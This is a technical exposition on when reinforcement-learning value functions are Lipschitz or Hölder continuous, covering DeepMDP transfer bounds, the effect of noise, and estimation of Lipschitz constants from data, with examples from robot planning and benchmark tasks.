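The DeepMDP bound multiplies the transition loss by $K_V$, so it needs a value function that has a Lipschitz constant. Smooth rewards and smooth dynamics do not ensure this, because discounting has to outpace the growth of distances, as in the value bound of Asadi and colleagues. If each step stretches distances by at most a factor $K$, the values of two states at distance $d$ differ by at most

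$$K_R\,d\,\big(1+\gamma K+(\gamma K)^2+\dots\big),$$

which is finite only when $\gamma K<1$. The right constant to use for $K$ depends on whether the actions are optimal or come from a given policy.

### The optimal value function

The optimal value function $V^*$ gives the largest value that any policy can achieve from each state. It solves the equation

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^*(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

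Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024) make $\gamma K_P<1$ a central assumption of their analysis of learned models in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*. Under this assumption, $V^*$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$. The constant $K_P$ is defined by comparing two states under the same action.

To prove this, we start from $V_0=0$ and compute $V_{n+1}$ by putting $V_n$ into the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose $V_n$ has Lipschitz constant $k$, and take two states at distance $d$. For any one action, the rewards differ by at most $K_R d$. The next-state distributions are at most $K_P d$ apart, so by duality the averages of $V_n$ under them differ by at most $K_P k d$. The expression in braces therefore has constant $c=K_R+\gamma K_P k$ for every action.

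Taking the maximum does not increase this constant. Let $a$ be the best action in $s_1$. The same action is available in $s_2$, where it is worth at most $c\,d$ less, and the best action in $s_2$ is at least as good. Hence $V_{n+1}(s_2)\ge V_{n+1}(s_1)-c\,d$, and the same holds with the states exchanged, so $V_{n+1}$ has constant at most $K_R+\gamma K_P k$. Starting from zero and repeating this step gives the constant $K_R(1+\gamma K_P+(\gamma K_P)^2+\dots)$, which never exceeds $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$. Each iteration multiplies the largest gap between $V_n$ and $V^*$ by at most $\gamma$, so $V_n$ converges to $V^*$, and $V^*$ has the same constant. The argument requires both states to have the same available actions, but a shield may block an action in only one of them.

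The proof does not use the optimal policy, which can be discontinuous. Suppose a robot moves on a line between charging stations at $-1$ and $1$, by at most 0.1 per step, and its reward is minus its distance to the nearer station. The best policy goes right from any position above 0 and left from any position below 0. Two robots that start on opposite sides of 0 therefore move apart, however close they start, so the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop dynamics is infinite. But near 0 the two directions are almost equally good, so the optimal value function $V^*$ is continuous there. Here $K_P=K_R=1$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the Lipschitz constant of $V^*$ is at most 10. Its actual value is about 6.5.

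### A given policy

The value function of a suboptimal policy can jump even when the dynamics and the reward are as smooth as before. Suppose the robot goes right only from positions of 0.3 or more, and left otherwise. From 0.3 it reaches the right-hand station in seven steps, and its value is about $-2.3$. From just below 0.3 it travels the long way to the other station, and its value is about $-5.2$, so the value function jumps at 0.3.

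The constant of the policy therefore has to enter the condition, together with the effect of actions. Write $K_P^a$ and $K_R^a$ for the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the reward as functions of the action, with the state fixed. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proves that if $\gamma(K_P+K_\pi K_P^a)<1$, then

$$K_V\le\frac{K_R+K_\pi K_R^a}{1-\gamma\,(K_P+K_\pi K_P^a)}.$$

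The proof follows the same iteration without the maximum. Moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$ with the actions held fixed changes the value by at most $(K_R+\gamma K_P k)\,d$. The move also shifts the policy's distribution over actions by a Wasserstein distance of at most $K_\pi d$, which changes the value by at most $(K_R^a+\gamma K_P^a k)K_\pi d$. The new constant is the sum of the two coefficients of $d$, and the formula gives the $k$ that this step leaves unchanged.

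Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, use one constant $K$ for both states and actions, so the condition becomes $\gamma K(1+K_\pi)<1$. They attribute it to Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010).

The sum $K_P+K_\pi K_P^a$ is an upper bound on the closed-loop constant, but it can be loose. The cart that moves halfway towards 0.8 uses the displacement $0.4-0.5x$, so $K_\pi=0.5$ and $K_P=K_P^a=1$. The sum is 1.5, but the closed-loop constant is 0.5, because the policy moves two carts closer together while its effect enters the sum as if it moved them apart. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward that depends on position with $K_R=1$, the sum gives no bound on $K_V$, whereas the closed-loop constant gives $K_V\le 1/(1-0.495)$, which is about 2. Feedback controllers are designed to reduce deviations, so the formula is least informative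 for the policies that engineers most want to certify.

### How strict the condition is

At $\gamma=0.99$, the limit of about 1 per cent growth a step lets distances grow by a factor of at most 2.7 over 100 steps, roughly the horizon for that discount factor. The factor over one horizon is similar for every $\gamma$ near 1, since $(1/\gamma)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ approaches $e$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In effect, the condition requires that trajectories barely separate over the period that matters to the value.

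Maran and colleagues call the condition very demanding and often unrealistic. They argue that $\gamma$ is usually close to 1 in practice, that a constant below 1 for the dynamics would make all states converge exponentially toward each other under the same actions, and that a policy with $K_\pi$ near zero hardly reacts to the state and so can hardly control anything. These objections are strong against the formula that adds up separate constants but weaker against the closed-loop constant, as the cart example shows.

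The condition $\gamma K<1$ is sufficient but not necessary for a Lipschitz value function. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, note that a constant cost gives a smooth objective whatever the dynamics. The optimal robot between the charging stations violates the condition and still has a Lipschitz value function. The condition depends on the worst single step, whereas the value function depends on growth over many steps. Suppose a system alternately stretches distances by a factor of 1.3 and shrinks them by a factor of 0.7. With $\gamma=0.95$, $\gamma K=1.235$, but each pair of steps multiplies distances by 0.91, and summing over all steps bounds $K_V$ by about $12.5\,K_R$.

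The maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average logarithmic growth rate of a tiny gap between two trajectories. After $t$ steps the gap is roughly $e^{\lambda t}$ times its initial size. Wang and colleagues assume that the gap never exceeds $C e^{\lambda t}$ times its initial size, for some constant $C$. The value function is then Lipschitz at the starting state whenever $\lambda<\log(1/\gamma)$, with constant $C K_R/(1-\gamma e^{\lambda})$, where $K_R$ is the reward's Lipschitz constant, including the effect of the policy on the reward. At $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold for $\lambda$ is about 0.01 per step.

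The Lyapunov threshold applies to one starting state at a time, while a transfer bound needs one constant for all states. The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, sends a position $x$ between 0 and 1 to $4x(1-x)$. Its steepest slope is 4, so $\gamma K<1$ requires $\gamma<1/4$. From typical starting points, a tiny gap doubles per step on average, which puts the Lyapunov threshold at $\gamma=1/2$. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) cites a 1983 theorem by Yamaguti and Hata that the value function for the reward $x$ has no derivative at any point if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. Near $x=0$, however, the map multiplies small positions by nearly 4, and the value function has infinite slope there once $\gamma$ reaches 1/4. No single constant exists from that value on, so in this example the cruder condition $\gamma K<1$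 gives the exact limit.

### Finite horizons

If only the first $N$ steps count, the sum has $N$ terms and is always finite:

$$K_V\le K_R\big(1+\gamma K+\dots+(\gamma K)^{N-1}\big).$$

Wang and colleagues point out that finite-horizon objectives are smooth when the dynamics are differentiable. But the Lipschitz constant grows with the horizon, and a short horizon leaves out later rewards. The two effects are as follows for $\gamma=0.95$, $K=1.1$, $K_R=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1.

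| Steps counted | Lipschitz constant | Largest discounted reward left out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 178 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1,791 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 147,904 | 0.0007 |

For any row of the table, the infinite-horizon values of two states at distance $d$ differ by at most the last column plus $d$ times the middle column. For $d=0.0001$, this bound is 1.56 with the row for 50 steps, 0.30 with the row for 100 and 14.8 with the row for 200. The best number of steps depends on $d$, and choosing it separately for each $d$ leads to Hölder continuity.

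### Hölder continuity when the condition fails

Suppose that $\gamma K>1$ and that no two states are more than $D$ apart. Two trajectories that start at distance $d$ are at most $K^t d$ apart after $t$ steps, and never more than $D$. The limits cross at step $T=\log(D/d)/\log K$. Before $T$ the discounted differences grow, so the last ones dominate, and they have size $\gamma^T D$. After $T$ they shrink from that size by the factor $\gamma$ per step. The whole sum is therefore proportional to $\gamma^T D$, and inserting $T$ gives

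$$\gamma^T=\Big(\frac dD\Big)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\log K}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Harder and Peitz work out the constant for discrete time:

$$|V(s_1)-V(s_2)|\le A\,d^{\alpha},\qquad A=\frac{K_R\,D^{1-\alpha}\log K}{(1-\gamma)\log(\gamma K)}.$$

For $\gamma=0.95$, $K=1.1$ and $K_R=D=1$, the exponent is about 0.54 and $A$ is about 43. Two states 0.0001 apart can differ in value by 0.30, which agrees with the table's 100-step row. In the borderline case $\gamma K=1$, the bound is $K_R\,d\,(\log(D/d)+1)/(1-\gamma)$, which is nearly Lipschitz because its ratio to $d$ grows only logarithmically in $1/d$.

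Maran and colleagues reach the same exponent $\alpha$ by applying the iteration used for Lipschitz constants to powers of distances. Their constant is infinite at $\alpha$, so they have to use a smaller exponent. For the two states in the example, their bound is about 1.9 at best. Wang and colleagues replace $\log K$ with the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, which gives $\log(1/\gamma)/\lambda$ at a single starting state.

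No argument from $K$ and $\gamma$ alone can improve the exponent. Maran and colleagues show this with the same kind of system as Wang and colleagues. Each step multiplies a position $s$ by $K$ and clips the result to $[-1, 1]$. In Maran and colleagues' version, the reward is $s$. The slope of the value function at $s=0$ is $K_R(1+\gamma K+(\gamma K)^2+\dots)$. With $K=1.15$ and $\gamma=0.75$ this equals 7.27, the constant that the Lipschitz theory predicts. With the same $K$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the slope is infinite and the exponent is 0.75. The value is about 180 times $s$ at $s=0.001$ and about 1,130 times $s$ at $s=0.000001$. Harder and Peitz find a continuous-time system whose value function reaches their bound at every distance.

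The point $s=0$ is an unstable balance point, like that of an upright pole, so nearby starting positions on either side of it end at opposite edges even without chaos.

### What Hölder continuity does to a transfer bound

If the model's value function is only Hölder continuous, the one line of the DeepMDP proof that uses duality has to change. Take the cheapest way of moving the real distribution of the next state onto the predicted one. Mass that travels a distance $d$ changes the average by at most $A d^\alpha$ per unit of mass, so the averages differ by at most $A$ times the mean of $d^\alpha$. The function $d^\alpha$ is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and for a concave function the mean of the outputs never exceeds the output at the mean (Jensen's inequality). The mean of $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, hence

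$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[V]\Big|\le A\,W(P,\bar P)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if half the mass moves 0.0002 and the rest stays put, the Wasserstein distance is 0.0001. The mean of $d^{0.54}$ is about 0.005, and $0.0001^{0.54}$ is about 0.007. Maran and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality a second time to average over states, so the version of the bound with average losses survives too. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

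$$\big|Q(s,a)-\bar Q(\phi(s),a)\big|\le\frac{L_R+\gamma A\,L_P^{\alpha}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ and $K=1.1$, a model error of 0.0001 enters the bound as about 0.007. If $A=43$ and the rewards are exact, the bound is 5.8, where values range from 0 to 20. For a neutral system ($K=1$), $K_V=20$ and the same model error gives a bound of 0.038. Lowering the bound tenfold requires a model error 10 times smaller for the neutral system and 72 times smaller for the system with $K=1.1$.

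Much of this loss is real, not an artefact of the proof. Suppose the real system multiplies a position between 0 and 1 by 1.1 at every step, capping it at 1, and the reward is the position. A model of this system adds 0.0001 to every prediction. Starting from 0, the real system stays there and receives no reward, but the model reaches 1 after 73 steps and predicts a value of 0.98. With a factor of 1 instead of 1.1, it would predict 0.038, exactly the bound for the neutral system. With the factor of 1.1, making the model's error a hundred times smaller reduces the gap between the true and predicted values only about elevenfold, from 0.98 to 0.086. The bound of 5.8 is about six times too high, but it reflects how slowly the gap shrinks as the error decreases.

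The exponent falls quickly as the horizon or the growth rate increases:

| Growth per step, $K$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Lipschitz | Lipschitz | 0.21 |
| 1.1 | Lipschitz | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.074 | 0.014 |

Maran and colleagues prove that value functions of Lipschitz systems on bounded state spaces are Hölder continuous, but the exponent can be too small for a useful certificate. For $K=1.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.0001 enters the bound as 0.38. For the error to enter as 0.01, the model would have to be accurate to about $10^{-19}$, which no learned model achieves.

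As with the coasting body, shorter time steps do not help, because they leave $\alpha$ unchanged. $\alpha$ is the time in which distances grow by a factor of $e$, divided by the horizon, also measured in time. For a weight on top of an uncontrolled one-metre rod, small deviations from upright grow by this factor in about 0.3 seconds, so a horizon of ten seconds gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.03. A controller that keeps the rod upright changes the closed-loop constant and can restore the Lipschitz condition, but only in the region where the controller succeeds.

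### Measured roughness

Wang and colleagues looked for this behaviour in three simulated control tasks. They fixed the starting state and studied how the total discounted cost changes with the policy parameters. They prove the same lower limit for the exponent, $\log(1/\gamma)/\lambda$, whether the starting state or the policy parameters vary. For each task, they drew a random neural-network policy and moved its parameters in tiny steps along an estimated gradient. To measure the exponent, they sampled parameters around the initial ones with various standard deviations and plotted the variance of the cost against the standard deviation on logarithmic scales. A slope of 2 indicates a Lipschitz function, and a smaller slope indicates an exponent of half that slope.

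The slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$. The exponent was about 0.43 for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, also at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the acrobot's cost curve had no usable slope anywhere. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the curve was almost straight at $\gamma=0.8$, visibly rough at 0.9 and jagged at 0.99.

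If the acrobot's exponent is as low as the theory allows, distances grow by about 28 per cent per step, and the exponent at $\gamma=0.99$ would be about 0.04. This is a rough inference from a single estimate, and the policies were random and untrained. A good controller might keep nearby trajectories close. Wang and colleagues cut off the sum after 1,000 steps, so the function they plotted is smooth at some scale, though perhaps one too fine to matter. The hopper's foot strikes the ground, which can make the cost rough for a different reason. The experiments make it plausible that ordinary benchmark tasks violate the Lipschitz condition at common discount factors, but they don't measure $K_V$ for any policy anyone would deploy.

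### How random disturbances restore a Lipschitz value

Noise in the system can make the value function Lipschitz even when $\gamma K$ is above 1. Let the next state be $f(s)$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, where $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$. Two states at distance $d$ then lead to two bell curves of the same shape with centres at most $Kd$ apart. The total variation distance between such curves is the probability that the noise, measured along the line between the centres, falls within half the separation of zero. This is at most the separation times the peak height of the density, so

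$$TV\le\frac{Kd}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Maran and colleagues prove the corresponding limit, peak height times shift, for any noise on a line whose density has a single peak. As in the simulation lemma, if rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the averages of $V$ under the two distributions differ by at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times their total variation distance, and so

$$K_V\le K_R+\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{K}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

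The value function after the first step only needs to be bounded, and there is no condition on $\gamma K$. The constants and transfer bounds below are for $\gamma=0.95$, $K=1.1$, $K_R=r_{\max}=1$ and a model error of 0.0001.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Limit on $K_V$ | Bound on the value difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 835 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 8,339 | 15.8 |

The Hölder bound is 5.8 without noise and still holds with noise, so adding noise of 0.001 gives no useful improvement. The upper bound on $K_V$ contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the transfer bound contributes another, so the result contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, as the simulation lemma does.

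The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. If $f$ jumps and the noise comes after it, two states on either side of the jump still lead to clearly different distributions, and the value can jump as well. Harder and Peitz instead add the noise to the state before applying the dynamics. Two nearby states then give overlapping input distributions, and no further processing can increase the total variation distance between them, so $f$ can be arbitrarily rough and the bound does not depend on $K$. They prove that the value function is differentiable in this case if the reward is bounded and differentiable. Their example is the logistic map at $\gamma=0.8$. Without noise, its value function has no derivative anywhere, but with noise of standard deviation 0.01 the slope is at most about 160.

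Noise in the actions smooths the value function less. Maran and colleagues study a learner that imitates an expert, and add noise to the actions of both. The noise makes the expected value a Lipschitz function of the intended action, which is enough to bound the difference between expert and learner without assuming that the system is smooth. The noise doesn't necessarily make the value Lipschitz in the state, because it may leave some parts of the state unchanged, such as the position of a body whose motor affects only its velocity.

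Adding noise for the sake of a proof also changes the system the guarantee applies to. Maran and colleagues trained experts with three algorithms on three simulated tasks, then added noise to their actions. In at least seven of the nine cases, performance did not drop significantly even when the standard deviation of the noise was close to half the width of the action range. But these tests measured average reward, and a policy that keeps its average reward may still hit a wall more often when its actions are noisy.

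Training can also remove the noise. Wang and colleagues observe that the best policies in most control tasks are deterministic, so training drives the policy's randomness towards zero, and the upper bound on $K_V$ grows as $1/\sigma$. In one of their examples, the noise width is a policy parameter. As the width approaches zero, the Wasserstein distance to the noiseless policy shrinks in proportion to it, but the cost differs from its noiseless value by at least a constant times the width to the power $\alpha$.

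## Estimating the Lipschitz constant of a real system from data

A transfer bound holds only if the constants in it are at least as large as the true ones. An engineer can often compute $K_P$ with calculus for a simulator with known equations, but has to estimate it for a real machine from recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. The obvious estimate is the largest difference quotient, which is the largest ratio of the distance between next states to the distance between starting states over all pairs of transitions with the same action.

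The Lipschitz constant is the largest difference quotient over all pairs of states, including pairs missing from the data. Without measurement noise, the largest difference quotient in the data is therefore a lower bound on the true constant, and usually falls below it, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

### Steep regions that samples miss

Consider a function on a six-dimensional state space in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 everywhere except in one small cube with sides of 0.1, where it rises in a straight line from each face to a height of 0.5 at the centre. If distance means the largest coordinate difference, the slope inside the cube is 0.5/0.05, so the Lipschitz constant is 10. The cube spans a tenth of the range in each coordinate, but it fills only $0.1^6$, or one millionth, of the space. The probability that 100,000 uniform samples all miss it is

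$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.90.$$

Every measured value is then 0, and so is the estimated constant.

Reaching the cube with probability 0.95 takes about three million samples, and a single hit usually gives too low an estimate. Most of the volume of a six-dimensional cube lies close to its faces, so the height at a random hit is typically only about 0.05. The nearest other sample is typically 0.04 away, and the largest quotient is about 1.4. A quotient near 10 requires two samples on the same slope inside the cube, one almost directly uphill from the other.

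*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, in which a differentiable function is steepest at a single point. A good estimate needs two samples close to that point, on opposite sides of it along the steepest direction. With $n$ uniform samples in $q$ dimensions, the probability that the error exceeds a tolerance $\delta$ is at most $3\exp(-n\kappa\,\delta^{2q-1})$, where $\kappa$ depends only on $q$. In six dimensions the exponent of $\delta$ is 11, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of samples the bound requires by 2,048.

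### What an estimator has to assume

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the constant unless the data include every possible input. The paper instead constructs a lower confidence bound, which stays below the true constant with a chosen probability of at least $1-\alpha$. This bound approaches the true constant as data accumulate, so the paper suggests using it as an estimate, with a large $\alpha$ to make it overestimate more often. But for $\alpha=0.95$ the guarantee is only that the bound lies below the true constant at least 5 per cent of the time, so it need not lie above the constant the other 95 per cent.

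*Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) also gives an asymptotic result. It estimates local moduli of continuity, which describe how much the output can change near a given point when the input moves by up to a given amount. Neither result bounds the error for a data set of a given size.

Every estimator of an upper bound therefore has to assume that the places nobody has sampled are not much steeper than the sampled ones. One way to make this precise is to limit curvature. Suppose that the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and that an engineer has measured it at points chosen so that no state is further than $b$ from one of them. If the largest measured slope is $\hat K$, then

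$$K\le \hat K+M\,b.$$

For $\hat K=1$, $M=2$ and $b=0.1$, the constant is at most 1.2. In the six-dimensional space above, a grid with $b=0.1$ has 15,625 points, and one with $b=0.01$ has about 16 billion. However, $M$ is itself the Lipschitz constant of the slope, and data provide only a lower bound on it too, so $M$ has to be known from the physics of the system.

A cruder method is to multiply the largest quotient by a safety factor. A factor of 2, for example, works if the steepest slope anywhere is at most twice the largest quotient, but no factor helps if the samples miss a steep region entirely and the largest quotient is 0. A safety factor makes sense when the engineer has reason to believe that the system changes little between neighbouring samples. The factor then serves the same purpose as $M\,b$, but its size is less explicitly justified.

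### Extreme-value fitting

Another approach estimates the maximum difference quotient from how large quotients thin out towards it. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) build on a 1996 method by Wood and Zhang and on its later use by Weng and colleagues to evaluate the robustness of neural networks. They repeatedly draw a batch of random pairs, compute the difference quotient of each pair and keep the largest, which gives a list of batch maxima.

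A theorem from extreme value theory describes such maxima for very large batches. Their distribution approaches one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

$$F(w)=\exp\Big(-\Big(\frac{m-w}{a}\Big)^{b}\Big)\ \text{ for } w<m,\qquad F(w)=1\ \text{ for } w\ge m.$$

Here $F(w)$ is the probability that a batch maximum is at most $w$, and $a$ and $b$ set the scale and shape. If this family applies, the upper end $m$ is the Lipschitz constant. Knuth and colleagues fit all three parameters to the list of maxima and add a margin to $m$. For a confidence of $\rho=0.975$, the margin is 1.96 times the standard error of the fit. They compare the fitted curve with the observed maxima in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If the test rejects the fit at the 5 per cent level, the method returns no constant.

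Knuth and colleagues note that the confidence level is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Passing the test means only that the data do not contradict the curve. The algorithm also fits and tests the curve on the same maxima, which makes the standard test too lenient.

The method can't detect a rare steep region either. Suppose a system has slopes of up to 1 almost everywhere and slopes of 10 in a millionth of its state space. If the samples miss that region, all the batch maxima lie below 1, the fit puts $m$ close to 1, and the test gives no grounds for rejecting the fit. The method still relies on an assumption about unsampled places, namely that the tail of the slope distribution continues smoothly beyond the data.

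### Measurement noise

Noise, by contrast, can push the largest quotient far above the true constant. Suppose the cart always moves by the same displacement, so that $K_P=1$, and a sensor reads its next position with a standard error of 0.001. With 100 random starting positions between 0 and 1, the two closest are typically about 0.0001 apart. The noise changes the difference between their next positions by about 0.0014, which gives a quotient of around 14. With 1,000 starting positions, the closest two are about a millionth apart and the quotient is around 1,400, so more data make the estimate worse. Knuth and colleagues mention the extreme case where two samples have the same input but different outputs, and the quotient's denominator is zero.

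If the noise never exceeds a known size $\eta$, one can subtract $2\eta$ from each output difference before dividing, and the largest quotient is again a lower bound. Otherwise one can fit a straight line to many samples in a small region. For 100 samples spread over an interval of width 0.1, with the same noise as before, the standard error of the fitted slope is only about 0.0035. But the line averages over the interval, so a steep stretch much narrower than 0.1 hardly affects it.

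Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, propose an estimator based on least squares regression that needs little prior knowledge of the function or the noise. They prove that it converges to the true constant under general noise assumptions, and report that it is faster to compute than earlier methods with that property. They also prove lower bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate a Lipschitz constant, with and without noise.

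When the system itself is random, $K_P$ measures how fast the distribution of next states can change with the current state. If the same noise is added in every state, the distributions from two states are shifted copies of each other, and the Wasserstein distance between them is the length of the shift. $K_P$ is then the Lipschitz constant of the average next state, which regression can estimate. If the size of the noise depends on the state, the average next state is not enough to determine $K_P$. For example, if the next state is 0 on average but its spread grows in proportion to the size of the current state, the average has a Lipschitz constant of 0 while $K_P$ is positive.

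### Spreading each sample's error over its neighbourhood

Knuth and colleagues assume that the real dynamics $f$ are deterministic, and estimate the constant of the difference $f-g$ between these and a learned model $g$. Both are functions of the state and the action together. If the model is wrong by 0.02 at a sample and the difference has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, then at a distance of 0.1 from the sample the model is wrong by at most

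$$0.02+0.5\times 0.1=0.07.$$

Estimating the Lipschitz constant of the difference $f - g$ directly is useful because the model $g$ reproduces most of the real system's slope. In a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the state stays the same when all commands are zero, so $f$ has a constant of at least 1, and so does $g$. Adding these constants would give a bound of at least 2 for the difference, whereas the direct estimate is about 0.22.

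The model is then trusted only near its training data. The trusted domain consists of all state–action pairs within a radius $r$ of a training sample, leaving out samples with unusually large errors. Let $e$ be the largest error at the training samples in the domain, and $b$ the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest such sample. The error anywhere in the domain is at most

$$\varepsilon=K_{f-g}\,b+e.$$

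Since everything is deterministic, $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the transition loss $L_P$ over the domain. The strict DeepMDP bound needs an upper bound on $L_P$ over the whole state space, but $\varepsilon$ covers only part of it, so the robot must also stay inside that part.

A constant below 1 makes this possible because the error bound then grows more slowly than the radius. In the example, a radius of 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.07. If the planner chooses only points within 0.03 of a training sample, the real system ends up inside the domain even when the model's error reaches 0.07.

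Small errors could still accumulate over many steps, so Knuth and colleagues add feedback. Their model has the form $g_0(x)+g_1(x)u$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the command, with at least as many command variables as state variables. After every step, the controller measures the actual state and solves a linear equation for the command that would take the model from there to the next planned state. The real system then lands within $\varepsilon$ of that planned state, however long the plan is, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle if none lies within $\varepsilon$ of the plan. The planner also needs the Lipschitz constants of $g_0$ and $g_1$ to check in advance that a suitable command always exists.

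### The quadrotor and the robot arm

Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-dimensional system, on a quadrotor with six state variables and six commands, and on a Kuka arm with seven joints. The table gives the estimated constant of $f-g$, including the margin, and the largest deviation from the plan they observed.

| System | Samples used for the constant | Estimated constant | Bound $\varepsilon$ | Largest deviation | Plans |
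|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 70 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.216 | 0.134 | 0.008 or 0.011 | 100 |
| Arm, no obstacles | 275 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 25 |
| Arm, moving from below to above a table | 1,696 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 20 |

For the quadrotor, Knuth and colleagues give the largest deviation as 0.011 in the text and 0.008 in one of the paper's tables. Both figures are at most a twelfth of the bound. In the two-dimensional system and near the table, the largest deviation was over 90 per cent of the bound, which leaves little margin if the Lipschitz constant was underestimated.

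A standard planner that used a learned model without the checks did much worse. On the quadrotor, its largest deviation per plan averaged 10.6 even with feedback, and one run reached 153. Its plan for the arm near the table ended in a collision. The new method had no collisions in 500 plans for the quadrotor among obstacles and 20 for the arm near the table. However, the arm's collision check relied on randomly sampled joint positions, and Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss collisions.

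### How confidence in the constant limits confidence in safety

The safety proof assumes that none of the three estimated constants is too low. With $\rho=0.975$ for each and independent samples, this holds with probability $0.975^3$, or about 93 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent is the probability that the proof does not apply, in which case it may fail for every plan at once. This is different from a collision rate, for which the 500 collision-free quadrotor runs provide separate evidence. If those runs were independent, they imply a collision rate below about 0.6 per cent in that scene, with 95 per cent confidence.

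Under the formula, raising the overall probability to 99.9 per cent requires $\rho\approx0.9997$ for each constant, which widens the margin from 1.96 to 3.4 standard errors. The quadrotor's estimate would rise only from 0.216 to about 0.224. Such a small change probably does not make the proof seventy times less likely to fail, as the formula implies, because the margin covers only the random error of a fit whose form is correct, and the larger risk is that the form is wrong.

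The samples may also miss steep regions, because the quadrotor's states and commands together have twelve dimensions. A region a third as wide as the domain in every direction fills less than two millionths of it, and a million uniform samples would all miss it about 15 per cent of the time. A hidden steep region is implausible in this quadrotor's real dynamics, since the simulated equations consist of smooth trigonometric functions over small angles. The estimate is credible mainly because these equations are known, which would not be the case for an unknown machine. A system that makes contact with its surroundings may have no finite Lipschitz constant.

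The search for a trusted domain adds a smaller bias. The algorithm enlarges the radius in steps, re-estimates the constant at each one and stops as soon as the radius exceeds $\varepsilon$. An estimate that happens to be too low makes the algorithm stop sooner, and $\rho$ does not account for this selection.

Misestimating the constant matters less when the data are dense. If the true constant in the earlier example were 1 instead of 0.5, the error at a distance of 0.1 could be 0.12 instead of 0.07, but at a distance of 0.01 it would be 0.03 instead of 0.025. Dense coverage takes far more samples in high dimensions. The nine million training samples for the quadrotor correspond to fewer than four per axis.

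### Constants of benchmark environments

Much theoretical work takes the Lipschitz constant as given. Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn a model from recorded data and add its past prediction errors to new predictions, so that a policy trains on realistic uncertainty. Their proof that the resulting values converge to the true ones assumes $\gamma K_P<1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $K_P$ is the Lipschitz constant. They test the method with $\gamma=0.99$ on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, but do not report $K_P$ for it.

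For the standard version of CartPole, the equations are public and a lower bound on the constant takes a few lines. Close to upright, gravity accelerates the pole's tilt $\theta$ at about $15.8\,\theta$ per second squared, and one step lasts 0.02 seconds. For a fixed command, small differences in the tilt and in its rate of change $\omega$ therefore evolve as

$$\theta'=\theta+0.02\,\omega,\qquad \omega'=\omega+0.316\,\theta.$$

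If $\omega=3.97\,\theta$, both differences grow by a factor of 1.079 in one step. With suitable differences in the cart's position and velocity, the whole difference between two states grows by this factor and keeps its direction, so $K_P$ is at least 1.079 however the coordinates are weighted. The condition $\gamma K_P<1$ then requires $\gamma$ below about 0.93, so the proof does not cover the experiment, which used $\gamma=0.99$. The method may still work at that value, and in the experiment it earned higher rewards than the same model without the added errors.

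*Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites measured Lipschitz constants between 0.22 and 0.82 for trained policies on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block. These constants describe the policies, not the environment.

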